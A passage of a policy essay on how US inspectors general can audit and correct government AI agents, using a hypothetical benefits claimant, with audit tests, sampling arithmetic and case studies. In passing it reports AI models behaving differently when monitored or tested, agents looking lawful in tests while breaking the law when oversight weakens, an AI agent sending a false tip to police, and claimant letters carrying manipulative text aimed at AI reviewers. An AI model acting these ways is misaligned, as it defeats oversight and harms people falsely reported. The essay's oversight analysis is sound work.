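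The person who knows most about the agent may work for a vendor. If a vendor's engineer wrote the instruction about unreadable attachments, that engineer is more likely than any caseworker to know how many cases it affects. Federal law protects contractors' employees who report gross mismanagement of a federal contract to an IG, but they may not know this, and they may think a confidentiality agreement forbids such reports. Contracts for AI agents should state plainly that confidentiality agreements do not forbid them.

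### When agents replace the people who object

Officials who receive an unlawful order can report it, refuse to carry it out, ask for it in writing or resign. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that replacing officials with AI agents could remove this check, because the agents may be much more likely than officials to follow unlawful orders. They call such agents "AI henchmen" and warn that a government staffed largely by them would be more prone to abuse and tyranny. They are mainly concerned with future agents that can do any computer-based job as well as a human expert.

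The argument depends on why officials obey the law. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists fear of prison, damage to reputation, the unpleasantness of lawsuits and congressional hearings, and personal morality. An agent that simply does what its user wants would by default lack many of these reasons. Suing the government afterward is a weak substitute, since legal immunity protects many officials and the public pays most of the damages. Few workshop participants disputed that liability would deter governmental AI agents less than it deters human officials, although such a workshop is likely to attract people who already take the problem seriously.

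Whether anyone reports an unlawful order depends on how many people know about it, as well as on their motives. Suppose an agency's leaders secretly order that every unreadable document be counted as a failure to reply, which the law doesn't allow. If 200 caseworkers have to carry out the order, and each independently has a 1% chance of calling the hotline, the chance of at least one call is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. If an AI agent does the work and only ten people see its instructions, the chance falls to about 10%. These figures are only illustrative, because real colleagues influence each other, but they show how using an agent can weaken this check even when each person is just as willing to report.

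Human staff are not a fully dependable check on abuse. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients unlawful automated debts, ran for years despite staff warnings. Officials also go along with abuses, and some commit them. Agents can make it easier to investigate who ordered an abuse. A manager can hint to caseworkers that denying claims will help their careers and leave no trace, but someone usually has to give an agent its instructions in writing. If the log survives, an IG can read the exact order. An agency that replaces caseworkers with agents therefore loses some witnesses but gains better documents. If it doesn't keep those documents, investigators are worse off than before.

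### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a legal requirement that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, be designed to refuse unlawful orders and to refuse unlawful means of carrying out lawful ones. In earlier proposals of this kind, programmers would translate a few rules into code. Current models can read and reason about statutes with some reliability, so a future agent could look up the relevant law and consult a lawyer in hard cases. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it government power.

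The workshop report favors using the law over ethics because elected legislatures make the law, it comes from a small set of recognized sources, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. No list of moral principles has these advantages. A refusal also happens before Dana loses her money, and prevention is worth more where later remedies are weak.

But a law-following agent might not have helped Dana, because nobody ordered it to do anything plainly illegal. It followed a careless instruction about attachments, and as far as it could tell, she had sent no evidence. Refusing illegal orders guards against officials who knowingly break the law, but many wrongful decisions come from officials who believe they are following it and from systems designed to follow it.

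A more basic objection is about who decides what the law means. An agent that had insisted on giving an IG wiretap records in 2015, before Congress settled the dispute over access to them, would have defied the Justice Department's official reading of the law. The agent might have been right, but the AI company that trained it would in effect have overruled the government's lawyers. Limiting refusals to clear violations, especially of core constitutional and criminal law, avoids much of this problem. It also leaves humans to settle many disputes about benefits, since benefits rules are rarely so clear.

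Developers may also be unable to build such an agent. The workshop report concedes that they don't yet know how to make agents that reliably do what their users intend, and making agents that reliably obey the law is unlikely to be easier. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can make legal compliance last and warns of agents that look lawful during tests but break the law when oversight weakens. The UK institute's finding that models sometimes behave differently when monitored makes this concern more plausible. An agency head who dislikes an agent's refusals could also buy one that refuses less often, so an outside body would need to enforce the requirement.

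Mistaken refusals would also hurt people. An agent that wrongly concluded that Dana's benefit was unlawful would stop paying her, as would one that ignored her photo. Any refusal should therefore send the case to a person within a fixed time, and existing payments should continue until then. This works only if the agency still employs people who can take the case.

### Should an agent report its own agency?

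A refusal alone may achieve little, since an official can reword the order or give the job to another system. The agent could also tell the IG, as a conscientious caseworker might, but wrongdoing is rare, so even a fairly accurate agent would send mostly false reports. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases a month, of which five involve an unlawful order. It correctly reports four of the five and mistakenly reports 1% of the rest, or about 100 cases. Only one report in 26 would be right, and a small OIG would soon stop reading the reports.

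A false report can also harm the person it names. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions that an Anthropic agent submitted a false tip to a real police department. That agent wasn't working for a government, but the incident is a good reason not to let an agent decide when to contact the authorities. Caseworkers might also stop using an agent that could report them, or stop writing candidly anywhere it could read.

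A safer design would give the agent no discretion over reporting. The software around it would copy every refusal, every human override and every change to the instructions into a database that the IG can query and the agency can't edit. These entries would not be accusations, and the IG could ignore most of them. But if 400 refusals followed a single change to the instructions, the IG could start by reviewing that change.

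## How to test an AI agent's decisions

With a complete action log, an auditor can reconstruct what the AI agent did to Dana, but the auditor has to test decisions to learn whether the agent was right and how many other claimants it treated the same way. Six tests cover most of the ways an agent can go wrong.

| Test | What the auditor does | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
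| File check | Compares each statement in a case with the source records | False or unsupported statements | Records the agent never opened |
| Re-decision | Has trained staff decide the case again from scratch | Wrong outcomes | The cause of the error |
| Replay | Runs the old case through the same version again | Causes, and answers that vary from run to run | Cases nobody picked for replay |
| Paired cases | Submits two files that differ in one trait | Whether that trait changes the outcome | Traits nobody thought to vary |
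| Group comparison | Compares real results across groups | Gaps between groups | The reason for a gap |
| Update review | Runs a fixed set of cases through the old and new versions | New errors after a change | Kinds of case missing from the set |

### Checking files against records: the FBI audit

The Justice Department's IG has published an unusually detailed example of a file check, although people, not software, prepared the files. When the FBI wants to search or wiretap someone on national security grounds, it applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The target isn't there to object, so the judge has to rely on the FBI's facts. Since 2001 the FBI has required investigators to keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement in an application. A supervisor then signs to confirm that the file contains this support.

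DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) examined whether errors the office had found in four applications about one person were typical. The auditors visited eight field offices, picked 29 applications from more than 700, and tried to trace each statement to a document in the file. The FBI couldn't find the original file for four of the 29. The other 25 all had problems, with an average of about 20 each and about 65 in the worst.

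After the auditors published these early results, the department rechecked the 29 applications and reported 209 errors to the court. It considered four material, meaning they could have influenced the judge's decision. One application said the target supported an organization, but left out evidence that the target had made the remarks behind this claim to provoke the police. In another 209 places, the files lacked proper supporting documents, which the FBI later found elsewhere. A wider inventory covering more than 7,000 applications turned up at least 183 files that were missing or incomplete.

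The FBI preferred to count errors per statement. It pointed out that reviewers had flagged only 64 of the roughly 2,651 factual statements in the first 14 applications it rechecked, or 2.4%. But the applications averaged about 189 statements each. If errors are independent, an application of that length has only about a 1% chance of containing none. On the same assumption, an AI agent that takes 40 steps in a case and gets each step right 99% of the time will make a mistake in about a third of its cases. An IG should therefore report errors per case as well as per step.

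The supervisors' signatures were weak evidence. The auditors found little else in the files, so they couldn't tell how thoroughly anyone had checked. The record of the caseworker's approval in Dana's case is more informative, since it at least shows that the approval took 11 seconds.

The audit also gives a reason not to let an agency judge its own errors. Field offices initially rejected 30 of the auditors' points that department lawyers later classed as errors. One office called a problem "subjective" that turned out to be a material omission. Another complained that the FBI was diverting effort into "picture perfect" binders, and the complaint had some merit, since 38 of the 209 errors were typographical. Auditors of an AI agent could avoid some of these disputes by recording whether each error changed the outcome. The Justice Department's IG left that judgment to the department.

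A more serious limit of a file check is that the auditors compared the applications' statements with the files but didn't look for contrary evidence elsewhere. In Dana's case, a file check would catch the statement that she "provided no evidence", because her photo is in the file, but it wouldn't reveal that the agent failed to open the January payroll records. The Justice Department has since begun separate "completeness" reviews to look for facts that an application should have included.

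### Deciding, replaying and varying a case

Trained staff can catch such omissions by deciding the case afresh from the original records. They shouldn't see the agent's summary or answer, since a reviewer who has just read that Dana gave no evidence may skim past her photo. Someone who starts with the records is more likely to wonder about the $500 and look at January.

Two reviewers should decide each case, because people also disagree with each other. If the reviewers disagree 8% of the time, an agent that disagrees with them 10% of the time may be no worse than a colleague. Schmitz and colleagues recommend comparing agents with the human process they would replace, and reviewers can do this by also deciding a batch of the caseworkers' old cases. The main drawback is the time this takes. If two reviewers each spend an hour on each of 300 cases, they need 600 hours, or 15 weeks of one person's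 time.

Replay is better for finding the cause. The auditor runs Dana's case through version 4.2 again, on a copy that can't send letters or stop payments, and changes one thing at a time. If a sharp photo produces the right answer, the image was the problem. If it doesn't, the auditor can try changing the instructions.

A case needs more than one replay, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the agent gets Dana's case wrong 15% of the time, a single replay will probably come out right, and the agency could call the original error a fluke. Twenty replays have a 96% chance of reproducing the error at least once. The replays should also look like ordinary work, since some models behave differently when they detect a test.

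To create paired cases, auditors edit a file so that two versions differ in one trait, such as the claimant's name or the format of a payslip. Suppose they submit 200 pairs in which one claimant sends a photo and the other sends a PDF of the same payslip. In 184 pairs, both get the same result. In 14 pairs only the person with the photo loses the benefit, and in two pairs only the person with the PDF does. If format made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time.

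Auditors have to guess which trait to vary, though, and real traits often occur together. People who send photos may also be more likely to have two jobs or an employer who pays late. Comparing real outcomes between groups captures the combined effect of these traits, even when the agency doesn't record which group people belong to. Researchers found, for example, that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at higher rates, although it doesn't record race. But a gap in outcomes isn't always an error. People with irregular pay may get more demands because they go over the limit more often. Auditors should therefore have staff re-decide cases from each group and compare how often the demands were wrong.

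### How many cases to check

Suppose an agent gets a share *p* of its cases wrong and auditors draw *n* cases at random. The chance that they see at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the error rate is 1%, each case has a 99% chance of being correct, so the chance that a sample of 300 cases contains no errors is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The auditors therefore have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. This figure and those that follow are illustrations, not estimates for any real agent.

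If the 300 cases contain no errors, the auditors can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. Even a rate that low may affect many people. An agent that handles 10,000 cases a month with an error rate of 0.9% gets 90 of them wrong.

Auditors learn much less about small groups from a random sample. Suppose 5% of claimants have more than one employer, and the agent gets 10% of their cases wrong. A random sample of 300 cases will include about 15 of these claimants, which gives the auditors a 79% chance of seeing at least one error among them. Often they would see only one, which could be bad luck, since even an agent with a 1% error rate would make at least one error in 15 cases 14% of the time. If the auditors draw 60 cases from the group instead, the chance of seeing an error rises above 99%, and they can expect about six. They then have to give those cases less weight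 when they calculate the agent's overall error rate, or they will overstate it.

Auditors can show that a problem exists with a sample they choose by judgment, but they need a random sample to estimate how common it is, such as how many people an agent has wrongly billed. The Justice Department's IG chose its 29 applications by judgment, so its results don't give an error rate for the 3,399 applications of that type over the five years. Veterans Affairs' IG did estimate an overall rate in its audit of incentive payments to health staff. It estimated that 30% of the payments over four years lacked forms, signatures or sufficient justification, at a cost of more than $340 million, according to the office's podcast, Veteran Oversight Now.

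### Why a model's errors cluster

Different caseworkers tend to make different mistakes. One might misread a date, while another misunderstands late pay. If 200 caseworkers get 1% of cases wrong between them, a claimant with awkward payslips will usually get someone who handles them properly. An AI agent is more like a single caseworker who handles every case. It could have the same 1% error rate but fail on nearly every case with a blurry photo, so a claimant whose phone takes bad pictures could lose her benefit every month.

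Clustering doesn't affect the sampling formula as long as auditors draw at random from everything the agent handled, but it makes shortcuts riskier. Version 4.2 was in use for only five weeks, so auditors who sampled only cases from March would have missed its errors.

Clustered errors are also easier to correct, because auditors who find one case with an ignored photo can use it to find the rest. The agency would have to find unrelated mistakes by 200 caseworkers more or less one at a time.

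### Audits that take longer than the model lasts

In 2021 GAO published an accountability framework for AI, which groups questions and procedures for auditors under the headings of governance, data, performance and monitoring. The six tests mostly concern performance. Recent audits of agencies' AI have apparently concentrated on the other headings. The tax IG examined how the IRS documents its data checks, and GAO examined the agency's inventory, staffing and management. Bracken reported that the Small Business Administration's IG asked for an AI governance board and a strategy for generative AI. These requests are sensible, but an agency could meet all of them and still run an agent that bills Dana by mistake.

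GAO's IRS review, which ended in March 2026, took almost two years. In the June 2025 inventory that GAO examined, 61% of the agency's AI uses were still in development. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The delay did limited damage to GAO's findings, because a software update doesn't fix weak staffing or poor record-keeping, but the same delay would have ruined a test of one model's accuracy. If each version of Dana's agent lasts five weeks, a review of that length would span about 20 versions.

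IGs can shorten the wait by publishing initial results before an audit ends. The Justice Department's IG released its first results on the FBI's applications on March 30, 2020, and the court ordered the government to respond four days later. The full audit came out 18 months later.

Veterans Affairs' IG did something similar with chat tools that clinicians use for patients' records. Its team finished the last interview for an early memo on December 10, 2025, and VA OIG (2026) issued the memo on January 15, warning of a risk to patient safety. The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. In it, the office also reported that the department hadn't labeled the tools high-impact and had likened them to search engines. The military news site Task & Purpose noted that the early memo ran to only two pages and described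 no specific cases in which the tools had put patients at risk. Because clinicians were already using the tools, warning them five months earlier seems worth the loss of detail. The memo may have been one of the last of its kind, since Mason has reportedly stopped issuing early alerts.

Early memos don't help with a version that arrives after the auditors leave, so the agency needs a fixed set of past cases with agreed answers to run through each new version before release. A better average score can hide new errors. If the old version gets 400 of 10,000 test cases wrong and the new one gets 300 wrong, the new version may have fixed 200 errors and introduced 100, and those 100 people would lose benefits that the old version paid correctly. Auditors should read each new error. The IG should also hold some test cases that neither the agency nor the vendor has seen, so that the vendor can't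 tune the agent to pass them. A change to the agent's instructions needs the same review as a new model, since an instruction caused Dana's problem.

The law could make some of these reviews compulsory. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a "material-model-change trigger", under which some updates would count as amending the rule the system applies and so require a formal process. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, versions, evaluation and monitoring. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards. Caputo expects this to cost less than case-by-case review because one evaluation can support many decisions. The reward for auditing is attractive, but an agency that chooses the auditor and the test cases could earn deference with an easy test. An IG's review of the audit would make the deference easier to justify.

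### Does monitoring turn the watchdog into a manager?

Continuous monitoring means tracking an agent's results as they arrive, such as how many payments it stops and how often claimants win appeals. Suppose an agent handles 2,500 cases a week and normally stops 50 payments, but stops 75 in the week after an update. Chance alone typically moves the weekly count by about seven in either direction, so the jump would stand out within a week, while an audit might not have started by then.

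Monitoring is good at detecting changes, but it can miss an error that has been there from the start. If officials gave the agent the instruction about unreadable attachments on its first day, the figures would look steady. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) raises the broader concern that monitoring may not work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at "unprecedented speed and scale". This concern is most serious for agents with open-ended goals. Dana's agent does a narrow job, and a trained person can check its answers, so its speed makes sampling more necessary but no harder.

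It is harder to decide what an IG should do when the weekly count jumps. The law leaves operating decisions, such as switching the agent off, to the agency. Agreeing on acceptable limits is little better, because an IG who has accepted an error rate of up to 3% can hardly criticize the agency for 2.9%. GAO's government auditing standards also treat ongoing monitoring of an organization's controls as management's job.

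But management may make little use of the results. DOJ OIG reviewed 34 reports from internal checks of the FBI's applications. The reports listed about 390 problems. The people who did the checks had deemed none of them material, and the FBI unit that kept the results hadn't examined them for trends. Justice Department lawyers did report on trends, but their latest three reports came out between 16 months and two years after the period they covered.

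The best arrangement is probably for the agency to run the monitoring and act on the results, while the IG has standing access to the same data and draws a small sample of its own. At 25 random cases a week, the IG would check 300 in 12 weeks. If a version of the agent were in use for only five weeks, the IG would check 125 of its cases, which gives a 72% chance of seeing at least one error if 1% of decisions are wrong. The IG could publish a warning at any time but wouldn't approve the agent, set its limits or switch it off.

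The separate sample matters because people may behave differently when they know an overseer is watching. Some German officials told Schmitz and colleagues that they had scaled back projects before involving compliance units. Program staff who know that the IG sees every chart might choose measures that make the agent look good.

### When the watchdog uses AI

IGs also use AI in their own work. VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025) describes tools that transcribe and summarize recorded interviews for audits, inspections and investigations, and a planned chatbot that would help staff find relevant rules. The office tests its tools on public data before authorized staff use them with the department's data, and an internal subcommittee monitors the risks. Testing on public data protects veterans' privacy, but public documents are probably tidier than a recorded interview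 in which people interrupt each other, so the tools also need testing on real transcripts.

*VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the office was using Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaires and physical observations from inspections of health facilities. Copilot Chat is also one of the two tools covered by the office's patient safety review. Daily use may help inspectors understand its faults, but it might also make them reluctant to call a tool they depend on unsafe. If the office uses the department's installation, it should make sure the department's administrators can't read what inspectors type, because a transcript could identify a whistleblower.

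The IG's early memo cited research finding that AI systems introduce errors or omit correct information in 1% to 3% of cases involving patient data, Task & Purpose reported. That rate may not apply to inspection interviews, which are a different task. But omissions would be a particular problem for inspectors. If a summary omits a nurse's remark about a broken alarm, the hazard could be missing from the report without anyone having decided to leave it out. Inspectors should read the full transcript of any important interview and use summaries mainly to navigate the other interviews.

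AI could also re-decide far more of an agent's cases than trained staff could, which would make the most expensive of the six tests much cheaper. But the two systems may make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent gets 100 of 10,000 cases wrong, 80 of them because of unreadable photos. The auditors' AI can't read the photos either, so it makes the same 80 errors and catches only the other 20. The IG would report an error rate of 0.2% when the true rate is 1%. A model from a different company might help, but it could fail on the same photos. A claimant's letter could also contain text meant to manipulate an AI, and text that works on the agent may work on the auditors' AI too.

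An IG can measure how often this happens. Auditors can plant known errors in 50 files and count how many the AI finds, as long as the planted errors include awkward ones like blurry photos. They can also have people re-decide 300 randomly chosen cases that the AI passed. In the example above, that would give a 91% chance of finding at least one of the 80 errors that both systems missed.

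## From a finding to a correction

An IG who has proved that an AI agent ignores blurry photos still can't order the agency to fix the problem. The finding has to pass through several steps before anyone corrects Dana's benefit, and the agency controls the timing of most of them.

### The path of one AI finding

The review of clinicians' chat tools at Veterans Affairs shows the steps well because the IG's office has published nearly all the dates in its June 2026 report and the early memo, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

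| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 14, 2025 | The IG's office opens the review |
| January 5, 2026 | It sends the department a draft of the early memo |
| January 15 | It publishes the memo |
| February 5 | It finishes analyzing the evidence |
| May 19 | The department replies to the draft report |
| June 11 | The office publishes the report with the reply attached |
| April 2027 | The department's target for carrying out all three recommendations |

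Before publishing a report, an IG sends the agency a draft so that the agency can correct factual mistakes and respond to each recommendation. This is fair but slow, and in this case four months passed between the end of the analysis and publication. Once a report is final, the agency can't hold it back. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IG must post it online within three days of giving it to the agency head.

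The agency must also make a "management decision", which formally accepts or rejects each recommendation and sets out what the agency will do. According to the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, a recommendation closes only when the agency has carried out its plan to the IG's satisfaction. Veterans Affairs accepted two of the three recommendations outright and the third "in principle". All three were still open in July 2026, according to VA OIG. If the department meets its target, it will do so 18 months after the review began.

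One recommendation is also easy to satisfy. Under it, the department would evaluate whether the chat tools should have the same safeguards as a similar tool that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. The department could do the evaluation, decide against the safeguards and ask the IG to close the recommendation.

The early memo led to changes sooner. VA OIG had found that the department's AI leaders had introduced the chat tools without coordinating with its patient safety center. A search of the system that collects about 180,000 safety reports a year found none that mentioned AI. By June, the AI leaders had given the center a seat on an AI committee, and the center was planning to add a category for AI errors to the reporting system.

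### Where findings stall

Mason, the department's IG, told NOTUS that she ended these early alerts because they were burdensome and not impactful. Two people said that Secretary Collins's office had complained that the alerts distracted senior staff. But Mason's own office wrote in its June report that the January memo had changed what the department did, so "not impactful" is a poor description of at least that alert. Alerts do have drawbacks, since they take staff away from the full review and may turn out to be wrong.

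Mason's end to advance briefings for Congress came at Collins's request, two people said, and it leaves committee members no time to prepare questions.

Some reviews end without a report. In January 2026, VA OIG terminated one on how the department's health system approaches hiring and attrition. The office's *Peer Reviews* says that it may end a project "overcome by events", such as a new law or a reform within the department, and that it posts a notice when it does. This is sensible when the problem has gone away. With AI, though, almost any update could count as such an event, because the agency can say that the agent the auditors tested no longer exists. An IG should still publish the results for the old version, since the people it harmed may be owed money.

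A finished report can stall too. In 2025, undercover auditors from the Homeland Security IG's office tried to get simulated weapons and explosives past airport screeners. They found serious weaknesses and questioned whether scanners could detect threats in the shoes that passengers no longer had to take off. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and let only 13 people see it, none of them a leader of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which would have to fix the problem.

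Cuffari, the department's IG, issued the final report on November 1, 2025. TSA's management decision was due within 90 days, by January 30, 2026, according to a senator's letter published by Capitol Releases. Cuffari's office wrote in December, February and March but got no answer. Noem, then the secretary, testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but Cuffari said he had received no "written or oral" evidence of this. In late March, the recommendations were still officially "open and unresolved".

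Spokespeople for the department and TSA also said they had taken the recommended steps, and they cited more than 1,000 undercover tests of their own, according to International Business Times UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. They may have fixed some of the problems. Keeping the details from the public was reasonable because an attacker could use them, but that doesn't justify keeping them from TSA. An agency could make the same mistake with an AI agent that screens for fraud, by classifying a weakness so tightly that the team running the agent never hears of it.

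### Telling Congress

The semiannual report is meant to expose delays like these by listing the recommendations that an agency hasn't carried out, but the report itself can be late. Reports covering April to September 2025 took an average of 106 days to reach the public, compared with 53 days in 2020 to 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service. The main cause was probably the 43-day shutdown, which began the day after the reporting period ended. If the shutdown stopped all work on the reports, it would explain 43 of the 53 extra days, and release times returned to normal afterward.

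The legal deadlines are loose. An IG has about a month to write the report, and the agency head then has 30 days to send it to Congress and, by the Partnership's reading, 60 more to publish it. A report that took 106 days would meet those deadlines. The Congressional Research Service counts the 60 days from when the agency head receives the report, which would make the same report about two weeks late. Homeland Security's report took nine months, which is late by either count. The IG's office said shutdowns had delayed its preparation.

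A seven-day letter, which an IG uses to report a serious problem, is much faster. Dana's IG could send one if the agent were wrongly stopping a hundred people's payments a month. But the agency head only has to forward the letter to Congress within seven days and doesn't have to fix the problem. An IG who wants to stay on good terms with the secretary may also never write one.

### How often agencies act

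Incomplete figures suggest that agencies eventually carry out most recommendations. At the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), HHS-OIG's *Recommendations Tracker* listed 3,529 recommendations as implemented since fiscal 2017 and 1,051 as unimplemented in September 2026. That is 77% implemented, and some of the rest were new. VA OIG's *Recommendations* showed 565 open in late November 2026 and 859 closed in the previous year. More than 70% of the open ones were less than a year old, but 15 had been open for over five years.

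Many corrections take a long time, though. In September 2025, HHS had 767 recommendations from GAO and its IG that had been open for more than a year. Agencies and auditors also disagree about when a recommendation has been carried out. In another of its annual reports, HHS said that 34% of 782 open recommendations were waiting for the auditors' decision, and that in many cases it considered the work complete. The law requires agencies to report on their open recommendations every year. When GAO checked 24 agencies in 2023, four had not given the status of each recommendation.

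Agencies have long failed to carry out recommendations from their inspectors general. In 2016, two Republican senators counted more than 15,000 that agencies had not carried out and put the cost at $87 billion, according to i360Gov's *Agencies Found to Be Ignoring IGs to the Tune of $87 Billion*.

A recommendation can be closed without being carried out. HHS agreed to four recommendations about contracts for its unaccompanied children program, and in February 2026 the IG's office closed all four as unimplemented. The closures may have been reasonable, since HHS says recommendations can end this way because a program or policy has changed. But agencies sometimes agree to recommendations with no plan to act on them, according to Paul (2026), in *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open*, a study for the nonprofit Program Integrity Alliance. Paul, who once worked in an IG's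 office, says recommendations also stay open because of leadership changes, scarce resources, vague wording and findings that arrive too late. Pressure from Congress helps, but Paul finds that Congress has become less engaged.

Vague wording is the easiest of these problems for an IG to fix. A recommendation to "strengthen oversight of the agent" could stay open for years, but an IG can tell whether an agency has followed one to "send every case with an unreadable attachment to a caseworker by June 1." The IG can check by giving the agent 50 files with blurry photos, and can repeat the test on each later version. If the problem comes back, the IG should reopen the recommendation.

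### What the usual measures miss

IGs mostly report their results as money, recommendations closed, and arrests or convictions. In its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), Veterans Affairs' IG office claimed a monetary impact of more than $2.26 billion in six months, or $18 for every dollar spent on oversight, and closed 481 recommendations. In its next report, the office claimed $4.8 billion, or $38 for every dollar. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Watchdog Reported $4.8 Billion in Impact. Then Came the Footnotes* (2026), about 80% of the $4.8 billion came from three reports that relied on projections and missing paperwork. The increase therefore probably doesn't mean that the office became twice as effective. Some payments that lacked the right form may also have been proper, which would leave nothing to recover from them.

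The other two measures have different problems. An IG can raise the share of recommendations that agencies adopt by asking for less, which is why POGO's *Watchdogs Need to Bark About Their Recommendations* argues that a rate of 100% would be a bad sign. Convictions are a reasonable measure of work against fraud, and the Partnership counted 189 in six months of 2024 at just four IG offices. But they are a poor measure of work on AI agents' errors, such as misreading a payslip, because there is usually nobody to convict.

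Paul Light's *Monitoring Government* (1993), a study of the IGs' early years, explains why offices tend toward results like these. Light distinguished between catching rule-breakers, rewarding good performance, and building an agency's capacity to do its job. He argued that IGs had concentrated on catching rule-breakers, partly because it produces quick results that are easy to count. Building capacity takes longer, and an IG can less easily claim credit for it. By this argument, an IG would get more credit for recovering money from Dana than for persuading the agency to hire someone who can read an action log.

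Prevented wrongful decisions are even harder to count, because the people spared never know they were at risk. Suppose Dana's agent wrongly stops 100 payments a month, each worth $1,200. An IG who gets this fixed after two months instead of 18 prevents 1,600 wrongful stops worth $1.92 million, none of which counts as savings.

An IG could estimate this benefit by measuring the error rate before and after the fix. If the overall rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, auditors would need about 1,450 random cases from each period to have a good chance of detecting the change. They would need far fewer if they sampled only the people who sent blurry photos. If errors in that group fall from 18 in 20 cases to 2 in 20, the fix almost certainly worked. IGs should publish these estimates alongside the amount of money they recover and the number of days between each finding and its correction.

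### Should a watchdog be able to stop an AI system?

All of these steps depend on the agency eventually accepting the watchdog's advice. The agent keeps stopping payments while the agency decides, which is a reason to consider giving the watchdog more than the power to advise.

| Power | What happens after the finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The agency decides whether and when to act | The harm can continue for months |
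| Duty to answer | By a deadline, the agency must fix the problem, pause the agent or give reasons for carrying on | The agency can ignore the deadline |
| Automatic suspension | The agent pauses if errors in a random sample pass a set limit | Luck affects the result, and an average can hide a cluster of errors |
| Direct order | The watchdog tells the agency to stop | The watchdog takes on some responsibility for the program |

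M-25-21, the federal policy on AI, already has a form of automatic suspension, since agencies must stop any high-impact use that doesn't follow its required practices. But a high error rate alone doesn't trigger a suspension. The agency also decides whether a use is high-impact. Veterans Affairs didn't label its chat tools high-impact, so it never had to choose between adopting the practices and switching the tools off.

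Waivers weaken the rule further, because a chief AI officer can most easily claim an impediment to critical operations for the systems an agency depends on most. The rule required the IRS to stop using the systems whose impact assessments were overdue in September 2026, unless it had waivers for them. The rule would work better if every waiver expired after a few months and the IG received the full reasons for it, not just the public summary.

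A limit on errors would be closer to what matters, but it has to allow for chance. Suppose the law suspends an agent when auditors find more than nine errors (3%) in 300 random cases. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time would have an 8% chance of being suspended through bad luck, and one that is wrong 4% of the time would have a 24% chance of avoiding suspension. An overall limit would also miss Dana's problem. If 1% of claimants send blurry photos and the agent gets nearly all their cases wrong, its overall error rate rises by only about one percentage point, so groups with known problems need their own limits.

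European Union data protection law lets national regulators ban organizations, including government agencies, from processing personal data. In 2018, the Dutch Data Protection Authority used this power against the tax administration, which was including self-employed people's personal identification numbers in their VAT numbers. They had to show their VAT numbers to customers, which exposed them to identity fraud. The ban took effect in January 2020, so the tax administration had about a year to issue new numbers. The order worked, but a year would be a long time to wait if an AI agent were stopping people's benefits.

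If IGs in the United States could shut down a department's systems, they would find it much harder to argue that they don't exercise executive power, and so harder to win protection from dismissal after *Slaughter*. Congress couldn't give the power to GAO instead, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.

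Another, more general objection is that a body with the power to stop a program shares responsibility for it. If Dana's IG could switch the agent off and didn't, the agency would say that the IG had approved it. An IG who later found a serious error would have to report having let the agent keep running, and might be tempted not to look for errors. This is close to the conflict of interest that Congress created IGs to avoid.

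The usual reply is that stopping something is different from running it. A court can block a policy without becoming the department that wrote it, and an IG who knows about a harm and waits 18 months also bears some responsibility. This reply is convincing for a short pause under rules that someone else has set, but less so for an open-ended power to stop any system the IG thinks is unsafe. To use that power, the IG would have to weigh the agent's errors against its benefits, which is management's job. At Veterans Affairs, the IG would have had very little information for doing this, since the department had no way to measure how widely clinicians were using the chat tools for patient care.

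The best choice is probably to require the agency to respond, and to pause the harmful action if it doesn't. The IG would publish the test results, and the agency would have 14 days to fix the error, pause the action, or publish reasons for continuing, signed by the agency head. If it did none of these, the law would pause the action automatically. TSA's missed deadline shows why the automatic pause is necessary. The agency head could still keep a bad agent running, but would have to do so publicly, and Dana could use the signed reasons in her appeal.

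### What a pause would cost

Switching off the whole agent could do more harm than the errors. Suppose that each month it approves 8,000 payments of $1,200 and stops another 200, half of them wrongly. Shutting it down for a month would protect 100 people from losing a total of $120,000. But if no caseworkers could take over, it would also delay $9.6 million owed to 8,000 people. Most of them would get the money eventually, but some would miss a rent payment while they waited.

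Pausing only the stops would protect the same 100 people and delay nobody's benefit. The government would have to wait for the $120,000 it was right to recover, and might never get some of it back. This is a much better trade-off, so pausing only the stops should be the default for benefits.

It wouldn't suit every system. If the IRS had to stop pausing refunds that show signs of identity theft, some of the money would go to thieves and probably never be recovered. In a case like that, the agent should go on flagging refunds, but a person should have to review each one within a few days and release it if the evidence is weak. The agency should have to show that it has enough staff for these reviews before it launches the agent.

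## Where the watchdog sits and who checks it

Congress put inspectors general inside agencies, but watchdogs can also sit elsewhere. Their location affects what they know and whom they can safely criticize. An office down the hall from the team that runs Dana's agent would hear about a new version first. An auditor who works for Congress might hear about it a year later, but has no reason to fear the agency head.

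| Location | What the watchdog gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| AI office under agency management | Sees systems before launch and can change them | Management sets its size, rank and priorities |
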